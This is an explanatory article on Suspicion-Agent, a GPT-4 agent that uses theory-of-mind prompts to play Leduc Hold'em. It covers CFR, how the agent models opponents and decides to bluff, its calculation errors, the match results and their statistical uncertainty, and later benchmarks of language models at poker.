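# Suspicion-Agent: GPT-4 playing imperfect-information games with theory-of-mind prompts

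## What is Suspicion-Agent, and what was it meant to test?

Suspicion-Agent is a program that plays card games by giving a series of prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model. Before it picks a move, it has the model estimate which card the opponent holds and what the opponent probably believes in turn. Its developers are Jiaxian Guo, Bo Yang, Paul Yoo, Yusuke Iwasawa and Yutaka Matsuo at the University of Tokyo, and Bill Yuchen Lin at the Allen Institute for AI. They posted a first preprint in September 2023 and published a revised version at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024. By default, the agent runs on GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version that newer models have long since surpassed.

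Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, asked whether a language model can play a game with hidden cards from a description of the rules alone, with no training on that game. The strongest poker programs of the time, such as DeepStack and Libratus, had to learn each new game from scratch through enormous amounts of computed play. The language model was given no practice games or worked examples, but it could draw on whatever its training text contained about cards, betting and people, and GPT-4 had almost certainly read a good deal of poker advice.

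Adding a new game takes little work. Someone writes the rules in a fixed format, plus a guide for turning the game software's numbers into sentences. In Hugging Face's *Suspicion-Agent-Demo*, the configuration file for Leduc Hold'em, a very small form of poker with six cards, is 2.64 kilobytes. The file for Coup, a game in which players bluff about which characters they hold, is 3.96 kilobytes. The team also tried limit Texas Hold'em, but because of budget limits, only Leduc Hold'em matches counted toward the results, so nearly all the evidence of the agent's strength comes from that game.

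### Leduc Hold'em

In an imperfect-information game, unlike in chess, each player has information that the other cannot see, such as a private card. The value of a move therefore depends on what the opponent holds. It also depends on what the opponent believes, because the opponent uses that belief to decide whether to call or fold after a raise.

Southey, Bowling and colleagues designed Leduc Hold'em in *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) to keep the strategic elements of Texas Hold'em in a game small enough to analyse fully. In their version, both players put in one chip before the deal. Guo and colleagues used the slightly different version in RLCard, an open-source toolkit for card-game research. The RLCard version works as follows.

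The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. One player, chosen at random, puts in a small blind of 1 chip, and the other puts in a big blind of 2. These bets are forced so that there are always chips to win. Each player receives one private card, and the player who posted the small blind acts first. A player can fold and give up the chips already in, call to match the other's bet, raise, or check when there is nothing to match. After the first betting round, the dealer turns up one public card, and a second round follows. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two per round. If neither player folds, a player whose private card matches the public card wins. Otherwise the higher private card wins, and equal cards tie.

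The loser of a game loses between 1 and 14 chips. A player who folds the small blind immediately loses 1 chip. The maximum of 14 is the sum of the big blind of 2, two first-round raises of 2 each and two second-round raises of 4 each.

Suppose Anna has the small blind and a Queen, and Ben has the big blind and a King. Anna calls, so each has 2 chips in. Ben raises, Anna calls, and each now has 4 in. The public card is the other Queen. Ben checks, Anna raises by 4, and Ben calls. Anna's pair beats Ben's King, and she wins his 8 chips. If the public card had been a Jack, she would have lost 8 chips with the same betting.

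Ben's last decision shows why good play involves bluffing, or betting on a weak hand as if it were strong. He can see his own King and a Queen, so Anna has one of the other four cards, which are two Jacks, a Queen and a King. This example ignores further raises and assumes that Anna reaches this point equally often with each card, always raises with the Queen and never raises with the King. If Ben calls, he loses 4 more chips than by folding if she has the Queen, and ends up 12 chips better off than by folding if she has a Jack. If Anna never raises with a Jack, Ben can fold his King every time she raises, and her Queen wins only the 4 chips he has already put in. If she always raises with a Jack, two-thirds of her raises are bluffs, and calling beats folding by almost 7 chips on average. If she raises with a Jack one time in six, a quarter of her raises are bluffs, and calling and folding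 are worth the same to Ben on average, so he cannot gain by choosing one over the other.

### Equilibrium play and CFR

A Nash equilibrium extends that balance to every decision in the game. It is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Facebook AI's account of the poker program Pluribus illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium strategy there is to pick each of the three options with equal probability, because the other player could exploit any fixed habit.

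In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays each seat equally often will at least break even in the long run against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy. Let $v$ be the average amount per hand that the first seat wins when both players follow the equilibrium, so the second seat wins $-v$. If only the second player switches to another strategy, the definition of equilibrium implies that they still average at most $-v$, so the first player averages at least $v$. By the same argument, an equilibrium player in the second seat averages at least $-v$. Over equal numbers of hands in each seat, the equilibrium player therefore averages at least $(v-v)/2=0$.

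Leduc Hold'em is small enough to solve exactly, and Southey and colleagues computed an equilibrium strategy for it. They note that no player can profit on average against that strategy, although a lucky player can come out ahead over a sample of hands.

Larger games call for approximation, and the standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) defines regret as the amount a player could have gained by following the single best fixed strategy in hindsight. CFR breaks regret up over information sets. An information set is everything one player can see when making a decision: the private card, any public card, and the betting so far. Leduc Hold'em has only hundreds of information sets, while limit Texas Hold'em has about $10^{14}$, according to *RLCard* (Zha, Lai and colleagues,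 2019).

The procedure, as *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lays it out, begins with a strategy that gives every action the same probability. On each iteration the program goes through the game tree. At each information set $I$ it works out the value $v(I,a)$ of each action $a$, weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead there. Subtracting the value of the current mix of actions gives the regret for that iteration:

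$$r^t(I,a)=v^t(I,a)-v^t(I)$$

A positive number means that the action would have done better than the mix. The program adds these up over iterations into a running total $R^t(I,a)$, and sets the next strategy in proportion to the positive totals:

$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(0,R^t(I,a))}{\sum_{a'}\max(0,R^t(I,a'))}$$

If the totals at a decision are −3 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, the program's next strategy there is to never fold, call a quarter of the time and raise three quarters of the time. When no total is positive, the program goes back to choosing each action with equal probability.

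The strategy can fluctuate from one iteration to the next, so CFR outputs the average over all iterations. If both players' average regret is at most $\epsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching away from their average strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the guaranteed convergence rate as $O(1/\sqrt{T})$ for $T$ iterations, so halving the error bound takes four times as many iterations.

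CFR+ is a variant of CFR that usually converges faster. As *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) explains, it resets any negative regret total to zero after each iteration and weights iteration $T$ by $T$ in the average, so that the crude early strategies count for less. The reset matters when an action looks bad early on. In plain CFR, an action with a total of −50 has to make up all 50 before the program tries it again, whereas in CFR+ it returns as soon as it has a positive regret.

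A player labeled "CFR" in a match is thus an approximation, and how beatable it is depends on how long the algorithm ran. This is usually measured as exploitability, which *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) computes by averaging what the best possible counter-strategy would win in each of the two seats. An exact equilibrium scores zero. Suspicion-Agent could finish ahead of CFR only if the CFR strategy still had mistakes or Suspicion-Agent was lucky with the cards.

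### Exploiting an opponent

An equilibrium strategy can win less than other strategies against an opponent who makes mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, while always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Departing from equilibrium play to win more from a particular opponent's mistakes is called exploiting the opponent. This is risky, because a player who always picks paper loses every round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors.

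Southey and colleagues measured how much a player can gain by exploiting an opponent in Leduc Hold'em. They drew a new opponent at random for each trial of 200 hands and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. They tested players that used Bayes' rule to update their picture of the opponent after every hand. The results of these players fell between those of the exact equilibrium strategy, which is cautious, and those of the best response, which is computed with full knowledge of the opponent. Two of the three Bayesian versions settled on a winning rate within about ten hands. The paper acknowledges that the test favored the Bayesian players, because the opponents came from the same distribution that these players assumed at the start.

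Opponent modelling can also fail in a way peculiar to poker. Southey and colleagues ran an older program that relied on observed frequencies and found that it could come to treat its opponent as always holding a winning hand. It then folded so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the error.

Besides CFR, Guo and colleagues chose three opponents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over many games. NFSP, or neural fictitious self-play, plays against itself and learns both its own average strategy and a response to it. DQN, or deep Q-network, is a general method for single-player problems that estimates the long-run payoff of each available action. DMC, or deep Monte Carlo, plays whole games against itself and trains a network to predict their outcomes from the moves made.

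None of the three was playing an exact equilibrium, and DQN can be far from one. When Zha and colleagues tested their own versions at Leduc Hold'em, CFR won an average of 0.08 big blinds per hand from NFSP and 1.25 from DQN. They had trained DQN against random players, who often fold for no reason, so it learned to raise or call at almost every decision. That works well against random play but badly against an opponent who notices it and waits for a good card.

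### Theory of mind

To spot such habits, Guo and colleagues turned to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and use them to predict what they do. They thought a model trained on human writing might have enough of this ability to work out how an opponent plays from a record of earlier hands. CFR, by contrast, plays the same strategy against everybody.

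The paper distinguishes two levels of theory of mind. First-order modelling is reasoning about what the opponent holds and will do, and second-order modelling is reasoning about what the opponent believes about the agent. In one example, the agent holds a Jack, the lowest card, and the opponent has called when a raise was possible. With first-order prompts, the agent takes the call as a sign of weakness, since an opponent with a King would probably have raised, and infers that the card is more likely a Jack or a Queen. The agent's Jack is still not the favourite against either, so it folds to keep its loss small. With second-order prompts, the agent also considers that the opponent cannot see its Jack. It raises because the opponent would take that as a sign of a King and may well fold a weak card.

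CFR can also learn to raise with a Jack, but it calculates how often to bluff from regret totals, without representing what anyone believes. A bluff alone is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. The second-order prompts were meant to produce a more specific kind of bluff, one made because a particular opponent's earlier hands suggest that they will fold.

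## How does the agent read an opponent and decide to bluff?

Suspicion-Agent chooses each move by sending GPT-4 a series of prompts and copying the answers into later prompts. GPT-4's weights don't change during play, so what the agent learns about an opponent exists only as text in its prompts.

### From the rules to a move

Guo and colleagues divide the work into these steps:

| Step | When it runs | What GPT-4 receives | What it returns |
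|---|---|---|---|
| Observation interpreter | Every turn | Rules, conversion guide, raw game state | The state in plain words |
| Reflexion and behaviour pattern | Start of each hand | Rules, record of earlier hands | Lessons from past hands, the opponent's habits |
| Card prediction | Every turn | Rules, state in words, betting so far, the opponent's habits | A probability for each card the opponent could hold |
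| Planning and evaluation | Every turn | All of the above, plus the legal moves | Several plans, a win rate and chip gain for each, and a move |

The written rules describe the game in general, what each action does, how to win a single hand, the payoffs, and how to win the whole match.

The agent has a conversion guide because game software stores a position as codes, which can mislead a language model. In Coup, each player starts with two face-down character cards and is out of the game once both are face up. Guo's configuration file for the game describes a position as a list of 21 elements. The first four hold the agent's own characters, elements 13 to 16 show with a 0 or a 1 whether each of the opponent's cards is still alive, and element 18 is the number of coins the opponent has. GPT-4 turns the list into a short statement of which characters each side can still use.

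At the start of each hand, GPT-4 reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. By default, this record includes the opponent's card even when the hand ended in a fold. GPT-4 then writes why it won or lost particular hands and what it should change, a step the paper calls Reflexion. In the same request, it describes how the opponent tends to play each card in each round. The team first designed these as two modules, then merged them because both needed the same input.

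In one sample, GPT-4 wrote that the opponent raises 70% of the time with a King in the first round, calls 60% of the time with a Queen and folds 60% of the time with a Jack. GPT-4 estimated these percentages from reading the record, without a separate step to count hands, and every later step builds on them.

On each turn GPT-4 uses these habits to assign probabilities to the opponent's possible cards. It then proposes several plans, usually one for each legal move. For each possible card it considers what the opponent would do, and it combines the answers into overall chances of winning, losing and drawing. The value of a plan is

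$$\text{expected gain}=\text{win rate}\times\text{chips won}-\text{lose rate}\times\text{chips lost}$$

GPT-4 picks the plan with the highest value, and it may add a remark to confuse the opponent. The program adds each finished hand to the record, and GPT-4 reviews the record before the next hand.

### Three planning modes

The agent can run in three modes, which differ in how much GPT-4 must infer about the opponent. Vanilla planning uses Reflexion and the planning step but leaves out the opponent's habits and the card prediction. Guo and colleagues describe it as treating all of the opponent's actions as equally likely, in which case the agent can learn nothing about the opponent's card from a raise. First-order planning adds the habits and the card prediction. Second-order planning, the default, adds questions about how the opponent sees the agent.

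In the earlier example, where the agent holds a Jack and the opponent has called, the first-order agent folds and the second-order agent bluffs. The vanilla agent calls to see the public card, which does not improve its hand, and then faces a raise. In another sample, the opponent responds to such a bluff by calling or raising back, and the second-order agent takes this as a sign of strength and folds. Over whole matches, vanilla planning called and checked the most, first-order planning folded the most, and second-order planning raised the most and had the best chip totals.

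The printed samples show why only the second-order agent was likely to bluff. In the first-order sample, GPT-4 estimated a 94% chance of losing and used it for both calling and raising. With that estimate fixed, raising with a bad card only puts more chips at risk, so it always looks worse than calling. In the second-order sample, GPT-4 estimated the opponent's response to each plan separately, so it could consider that a raise might make the opponent fold, which is the reason to bluff.

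Guo and colleagues move from first-order to second-order planning just by adding questions to the prompt. They ask GPT-4 when the opponent is likely to react to the agent's actions and when the opponent will decide based only on their own card. They also ask what the opponent, who sees the agent's actions but not its card, probably believes about how the agent plays each card.

Earlier agent models, such as the one Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij built in 2013, calculated beliefs about beliefs explicitly. Such an agent runs its first-order model from the opponent's position to predict the opponent's move, then chooses its own move in response. Each further level of reasoning repeats the calculation. Guo and colleagues write that they were surprised they could replace this with a few more lines of prompt. Prompting is simpler, but the program doesn't ensure that GPT-4's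 answer about the opponent's beliefs agrees with its other numbers, or that its move depends on that answer.

### A worked bluff

The paper's appendix prints a full second-order answer. The agent has the big blind and a Jack. The opponent has called, so each player has 2 chips in the pot, and the agent can raise, check or fold. GPT-4 estimates that the opponent has a Jack with probability 70%, a Queen with 20% and a King with 10%. It also expects an opponent with a Jack to fold to a raise 80% of the time. It multiplies 70% by 80% to get a 56% chance of winning, counts the other 44% as losses, and puts 3 chips at stake either way:

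$$0.56\times3-0.44\times3=+0.36$$

GPT-4 values checking at −1.44 chips and folding at 0, so it raises.

The paper does not check whether these probabilities follow from GPT-4's own description of the opponent. The calculation below is therefore not from the paper. It applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4's own figures and the known deck. With one Jack in the agent's hand, the five unseen cards are one Jack, two Queens and two Kings. GPT-4 said that the opponent calls 70% of the time with a Jack, 40% with a Queen and 20% with a King. The posterior for each card is the number of unseen copies times the call rate, divided by the total for all three cards. For the Jack this gives

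$$P(\text{Jack}\mid\text{call})=\frac{1\times0.7}{1\times0.7+2\times0.4+2\times0.2}=\frac{0.7}{1.9}\approx0.37$$

| Opponent's card | Unseen copies | Call rate | Fold rate after a raise | GPT-4's probability | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 37% |
| Queen | 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| King | 2 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 21% |

GPT-4 thus made the Jack almost twice as likely as its own figures imply. It seems to have confused the chance of a call given a Jack, which is 70%, with the chance of a Jack given a call. It also ignored the fact that only one Jack was left. The same confusion appears in the first-order sample, where GPT-4 expected an opponent with a King to raise 70% of the time in the first round and 80% in the second, and after each raise gave that same figure as the probability of a King.

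In this hand, GPT-4 would have done better to ignore the call. The deck alone gives probabilities of 20% for Jack, 40% for Queen and 40% for King. Correcting those to the true posterior requires moving 19 percentage points of probability between cards, compared with 33 for GPT-4's estimate.

With the corrected probabilities, a raise makes the opponent fold about 46% of the time:

$$0.37\times0.8+0.42\times0.4\approx0.46$$

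With the corrected rate, GPT-4's formula gives the raise a value of about −0.22 chips instead of +0.36. GPT-4's 56% also leaves out the fact that a Queen sometimes folds. Including those folds would have raised it to 64%, further from the corrected rate.

GPT-4 would have folded based on that number alone, because it valued folding at 0. But folding loses the 2 chips already in the pot, so its value is −2, and raising is still clearly better. GPT-4 got this right in the first-order sample, where it counted the 8 chips it believed it had put in as a loss if it folded. Here it overvalued both bluffing and folding, so the two errors didn't change its choice.

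The stakes in GPT-4's formula are also wrong. A raise brings the agent's bet to 4 chips and leaves the opponent's at 2, so the agent wins 2 chips if the opponent folds and loses 4 if it loses a showdown. The agent does not always lose when the opponent calls. It ties if the opponent has the other Jack, and against a Queen or a King it has a one in four chance of winning because the public card may be the last Jack. If there is no further betting, raising breaks even on average, checking loses about 0.63 chips and folding loses 2. The bluff was therefore the best of the three moves if GPT-4 had read the opponent correctly. Against an opponent who never folds, the same raise would lose about 1.3 chips on average, so the bluff's value depends on the fold rates that GPT-4 took from the record.

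GPT-4 predicted that after a raise, the opponent would think the agent held a King with 80% probability and a Queen with 20%. These estimates had no visible effect on the win-rate calculation, because its 80% fold rate came from the list of the opponent's habits.

They also conflict with another part of the same answer, in which GPT-4 supposed that the opponent expects it to raise 60% of the time with a Jack, 70% with a Queen and 80% with a King. An opponent who holds a Jack and believes this would think the agent had a 40% chance of holding a King before the raise and only a 44% chance after it. The raise therefore gives the opponent little reason to fear a higher card. GPT-4 justified the bluff by saying that the raise would make the opponent believe it had a higher card, but this does not fit its own account of what the opponent expects.

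### Calculation errors, cost and newer models

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 often gets such calculations wrong, particularly when it has to average over the opponent's possible cards. In the first-order sample, the agent has a Jack against a public Queen, and GPT-4 gives a raise a 94% chance of losing 12 chips. It multiplies these to get a loss of 15.6 chips instead of 11.28. The error did no harm because folding, which loses 8 chips, was the best option either way.

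The team also saw the quality of GPT-4's answers fall rapidly as the rules, conversion guide and instructions for each step made prompts longer. To save money, they combined planning and evaluation in one request, which made the answers longer and, they believe, somewhat worse. The output was very sensitive to wording, so they gave GPT-4 templates to fill in.

The agent plans only one step at a time, so when it considers a raise, it does not work out what it would do if the opponent raised back. Methods such as Tree-of-Thoughts, which has a model explore and compare several lines of reasoning, can search several steps ahead, but the team left them out because of the computing cost. Even without them, a single hand of Leduc Hold'em took several minutes and cost nearly one dollar. A 100-hand match therefore cost almost $100, which largely explains why the matches were so short.

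The paper suggests passing parts of the problem to specialized tools, and later work supports this for the probability calculations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a task with eight invented classes of protein. The models received starting probabilities and exact rules for how likely each measurement was for each class, and had to update their probabilities after each of six measurements. With reasoning off, all five models diverged substantially from Bayes' rule. The three that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer with it on. Their remaining mistakes were numerical slips, whereas GPT-4 used the wrong method with the Jack. In a harder version that called for simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the ideal calculation when it had Python.

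A current reasoning model should therefore easily derive 37%, 42% and 21% from the call rates. The protein task supplied those rates, but a card player has to infer them from a limited number of hands.

Tests in actual card games are less encouraging. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models in several small games, including Leduc Hold'em, and compared their stated beliefs with the posterior against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. On average, the models misplaced 25 to 29 percentage points of probability, while a player who never updated would have misplaced 17 to 23 points. The models therefore made the same kind of misreading as GPT-4 did with its Jack.

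An accurate belief also has to lead to a good move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in a three-player poker variant, among other games. Writing a belief about the game into the prompt changed the models' moves a good deal but did not consistently make them win more. Suspicion-Agent relies on this step every time it passes a card prediction to the planner. The study also decoded beliefs from the models' internal activity in simple repeated games with two actions. In about 95% of those games, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play, and beliefs that the models stated in words showed the same pattern. These results are an argument for letting ordinary code choose the move once the model has stated its belief.

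*SAGE* (2026) describes a Leduc Hold'em agent that starts each decision from how often an equilibrium player would take each action, then adjusts according to numerical beliefs about the type of opponent. With a Jack and no betting yet, the equilibrium strategy is to check 92.4% of the time and bet 7.6%, so the agent starts from a check. It can still depart from equilibrium play, and in one hand it made a call that the equilibrium strategy never makes, because it believed the opponent was betting with many weak cards and the pot offered 4 to 1. Suspicion-Agent lacks this safer starting point, so when GPT-4 misjudges how often an opponent folds, nothing else in the program corrects the bluff.

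## Did it beat the poker algorithms?

Suspicion-Agent won chips from all three learned baselines. It beat the equilibrium algorithm in the 2023 preprint but lost to it in the 2024 version. The matches were very short, and only the win over NFSP is too large to attribute to luck.

Guo and colleagues ran two kinds of Leduc Hold'em match. In the first, the agent played 100 hands against each opponent, with different cards each time. In the second, it played 50 hands against CFR or DMC, then played the same deals again with the seats swapped. Each side therefore played the cards the other had received, which removes some of the luck of the deal. The table shows the agent's net chips.

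| Match | 2023 preprint | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP, 100 hands | +142 | +142 |
| DQN, 100 hands | +45 | +45 |
| DMC, 100 hands | +24 | +24 |
| CFR (2023) or CFR+ (2024), 100 hands | +37 | −22 |
| Average of these four | +62 | +47.25 |
| CFR or CFR+, same 50 hands from each seat | +11 and +37 | +1 and −16 |
| DMC, same 50 hands from each seat | +4 and +36 | +11 and +36 |

### What changed between the versions

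In the preprint, Guo and colleagues wrote that the agent outperformed every baseline and that its average was about 200% above the second-best. In the 2024 version, CFR+ replaces CFR as the equilibrium algorithm, without explanation. The margin over the second-best is about 25%, and the abstract states that the agent "still cannot beat Nash-Equilibrium algorithms". The other players' results against the equilibrium algorithm also changed. CFR lost 16 chips to DMC in the preprint, but CFR+ beat every opponent, including DMC by 15 chips.

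Some of the 2024 text still matches the preprint's results instead of the new ones. It says the agent wins in both seats, but the table beside it shows +1 and −16 against CFR+. The limitations section cites superior performance against four baselines, although the agent lost to one of them. Another table gives the average of −16 and +36 as +36.5, the preprint's figure, when it should be +10. The main table also keeps the preprint's averages for NFSP, DQN and DMC. The individual match results are therefore a better guide to the 2024 findings than the summaries.

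The GPT-4 agent's margins over the second-best player mean little in either version of the paper, because the averages cover different opponents. The GPT-4 agent never played the weaker agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but both runners-up did. DQN came second in the preprint only because it won 200 chips from the GPT-3.5 agent. It lost to CFR, DMC and the GPT-4 agent. CFR+ came second in 2024 with an average of 38.4, which includes 126 chips from the GPT-3.5 agent.

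### How much was luck?

A fully converged equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average over both seats, so the preprint's +37 must come from luck, an unconverged CFR, or both. The 2024 paper does not report how many iterations CFR+ ran or how exploitable its strategy was, so it is unclear how close CFR+ was to equilibrium play.

Neither version's results tables give margins of error, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that half of all hands end with a 2-chip result and half with a 6-chip result, and that two equal players each win half the time. The standard deviation for one hand, a measure of how widely results spread around the average, is then

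$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2+6^2}{2}}\approx4.5\text{ chips}$$

The standard deviation of the total result over 100 independent hands is $4.5\times\sqrt{100}=45$ chips. If two players were equally good, one would win more than 45 chips from the other in about a third of such matches, and more than 90 in about one in twenty.

By this estimate, the results against DQN, DMC, CFR and CFR+ could all have come from evenly matched players. Luck alone could also easily have produced the change from +37 to −22, a difference of 59 chips, because the difference between two separate matches has a standard deviation of about 64 chips. The paper reversed its conclusion about equilibrium algorithms based on this change. The newer conclusion is still more believable, mainly because theory predicts it.

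If the agent's true loss to CFR+ were 0.22 chips per hand, it would take about 1,600 hands to distinguish that from zero with 95% confidence. At nearly a dollar per hand, a match that long would have cost about $1,600.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that 100 hands is not many and say their budget allowed no more. In defense of the result, they say the agent did well against four opponents with different styles and won from both seats with the same cards. They conclude that it is safe to say the agent can "potentially" outperform earlier methods.

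Consistency across opponents is some evidence of an edge. A player with no edge would win all four matches only one time in 16, so the argument was reasonable in 2023. But such a player would win at least three of the four about five times in 16, and the 2024 version reports only three wins. The argument about seats fails against CFR+, because the agent lost 15 chips over the two sets of 50 hands. It is stronger against DMC, where the agent won 71 chips over all 200 hands. That is only slightly more than one standard deviation, although replaying the cards should have reduced the effect of luck somewhat.

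### The win over NFSP

The 142 chips won from NFSP are about three standard deviations above zero. According to Guo and colleagues, NFSP always called, which probably made the pots larger and the results more variable than estimated. But even if the standard deviation were 6 chips per hand, a 142-chip win would be unlikely between equal players.

NFSP never folded, so bluffing it was useless. The way to beat such an opponent is to bet good cards and keep the pot small with bad ones, and Guo and colleagues report that the agent raised less and called more against NFSP than against CFR+. The agent probably exploited NFSP's never folding, since CFR+, which plays the same way against every opponent, won only 21 chips from NFSP. DQN never folded either, so two of the agent's three wins came against opponents it could not have bluffed.

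The match against NFSP also accounts for most of the agent's average, contributing 142 of the net 189 chips it won across the four matches. Without that match, the average falls from +47.25 to about +16 chips per 100 hands, well within the range of luck.

A large win over a weak opponent does not show that a strategy is sound. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle players, which exploit one opponent's mistakes but are easy to exploit themselves, so it measures exploitability instead. Guo and colleagues report no exploitability figure for Suspicion-Agent, and none of their opponents adapted during a match. A human who noticed how often the agent bluffs might have done much better against it than CFR+ did.

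### Playing without hindsight

By default, Suspicion-Agent can see folded cards, which poker players normally cannot, and this makes an opponent's habits much easier to learn. Guo and colleagues therefore also ran matches without this hindsight observation and asked GPT-4 to infer the opponent's card from the result and what the agent had seen.

| Opponent | With hindsight | Without hindsight |
|---|---|---|
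| CFR+, 100 hands | −22 | −42 |
| DMC, 100 hands | +24 | +51 |
| CFR+, 50 hands | −16 | −45 |
| DMC, 50 hands | +36 | +18 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the 100-hand results to the agent bluffing less when it had less information. In their view, this lost it chips against CFR+ but helped against DMC, where it had been bluffing too much. The 50-hand results do not support the explanation for DMC, since the agent did worse against DMC without hindsight. All four differences could be due to luck. The agent could evidently still play without seeing folded cards, but these matches are too short to show how much it gained from seeing them.

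### Other models with the same prompts

The 2024 version adds results for four smaller open models running the same agent. Mistral-v2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama3-8B all lost chips overall, but Microsoft's Phi3-medium did about as well as GPT-4. It won 82 chips from DMC, 57 from DQN and 36 from NFSP, and lost 14 to CFR+, for an average gain of about 40. It did better than GPT-4 against every opponent except NFSP.

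These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that only GPT-4 can play Leduc Hold'em well. The limitations section even states that the team tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Phi3-medium's lead in three matches does not prove that it was the better player, but the results also don't show that the agent needed a model as large and expensive as GPT-4.

Models can also do fairly well without the agent's opponent-modelling prompts. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight plain models that didn't use them. Each model played 50 hands against each of the four algorithms, then replayed the same hands from the other seat.

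| Model | Prompts | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Suspicion-Agent | +142 | +45 | +24 | −22 |
| GPT-3.5 | Suspicion-Agent | +3 | −200 | +49 | −126 |
| Phi3-medium | Suspicion-Agent | +36 | +57 | +82 | −14 |
| Llama3-8B | Suspicion-Agent | −61 | −67 | +54 | −103 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Plain | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 |
| GPT-4o | Plain | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 |
| o4-mini | Plain | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 |
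| Llama3-8B | Plain | −77.5 | −108.5 | −90 | −71 |

Two plain OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o, beat DQN by slightly more than Suspicion-Agent did and lost about as much or less to CFR+. They also beat NFSP, though by much less. So a capable model can beat some of these algorithms without being prompted to think about the opponent's beliefs. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have trained the opposing algorithms differently.

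Against DMC, however, all six models that ran the agent's prompts won, and all eight plain models lost. The prompts may have helped, since Guo and colleagues' simpler planning modes also lost to DMC. Dai and colleagues may also have used a stronger DMC. Testing GPT-4o with and without the prompts against the same copy of DMC would help settle the question.

CFR+ beat all 13 models, including Llama3-8B with and without the agent's prompts. This is much better evidence than any single match would be that language models of this period could not play as well as an equilibrium algorithm, even in a game with six cards.

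### Why the plain models lost

Dai and colleagues read the models' explanations of their moves and found three recurring flaws. The models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out the best action. They also misjudged basic facts. In a hand of Texas Hold'em, GPT-4o described a King and a 10 of different suits as weak and favored folding, although that hand wins about 60% of the time. Finally, the models' actions didn't always match their reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a 10 and a 3, but then raised.

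To measure these flaws, the team had GPT-4.1-mini rate 20 explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. At Leduc Hold'em, o4-mini's explanations had the best scores overall, with 1.80 for avoiding rules of thumb, 1.56 for factual accuracy and 1.85 for acting on its own reasoning. Yet o4-mini won fewer chips than GPT-4.1-mini, which averaged 1.52 across the three scores. Models that gave better explanations did not reliably get better results, at least over matches this short.

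To fix these flaws, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward moves that a CFR solver rated highly. This cut the model's losses against CFR+ from 68.5 chips to 34, but it still made many factual mistakes.

Their more successful system, ToolPoker, trains the same model to call a solver for the best move and for figures such as its chance of winning. It won 11.5 chips from NFSP, 18 from DQN and 1 from DMC, and lost 3 to CFR+. Dai and colleagues attribute the loss to occasional errors in calling the solver, but 3 chips is far too small a margin to distinguish from a tie. ToolPoker plays well because its moves come from the solver, so its results are a poor measure of the language model's own skill at poker. ToolPoker also won less from NFSP and DQN than plain GPT-4o did, as expected of a player that stays close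 to equilibrium.

### How well do newer models play?

Most recent tests use two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a far larger game in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had plain models each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. They used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from each result. It cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

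GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands, more than twice as much as a program that folded at every opportunity. No model in the study broke even. GPT-5.3 came closest, losing 16. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Some of the remaining errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards were the same suit in about 2% of hands, and GPT-4 sometimes misread its cards entirely. The models were also too predictable. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much a player could win by noticing such patterns.

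Expert advice reduces the losses considerably. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote a program that classifies each situation, looks up advice written by experienced players and limits the model to a few sensible moves. The model chooses among them, and no solver runs during play. The table gives results against GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per 100 hands, with one standard error.

| Player | Plain | With PokerSkill |
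|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Rules alone, no language model | n/a | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

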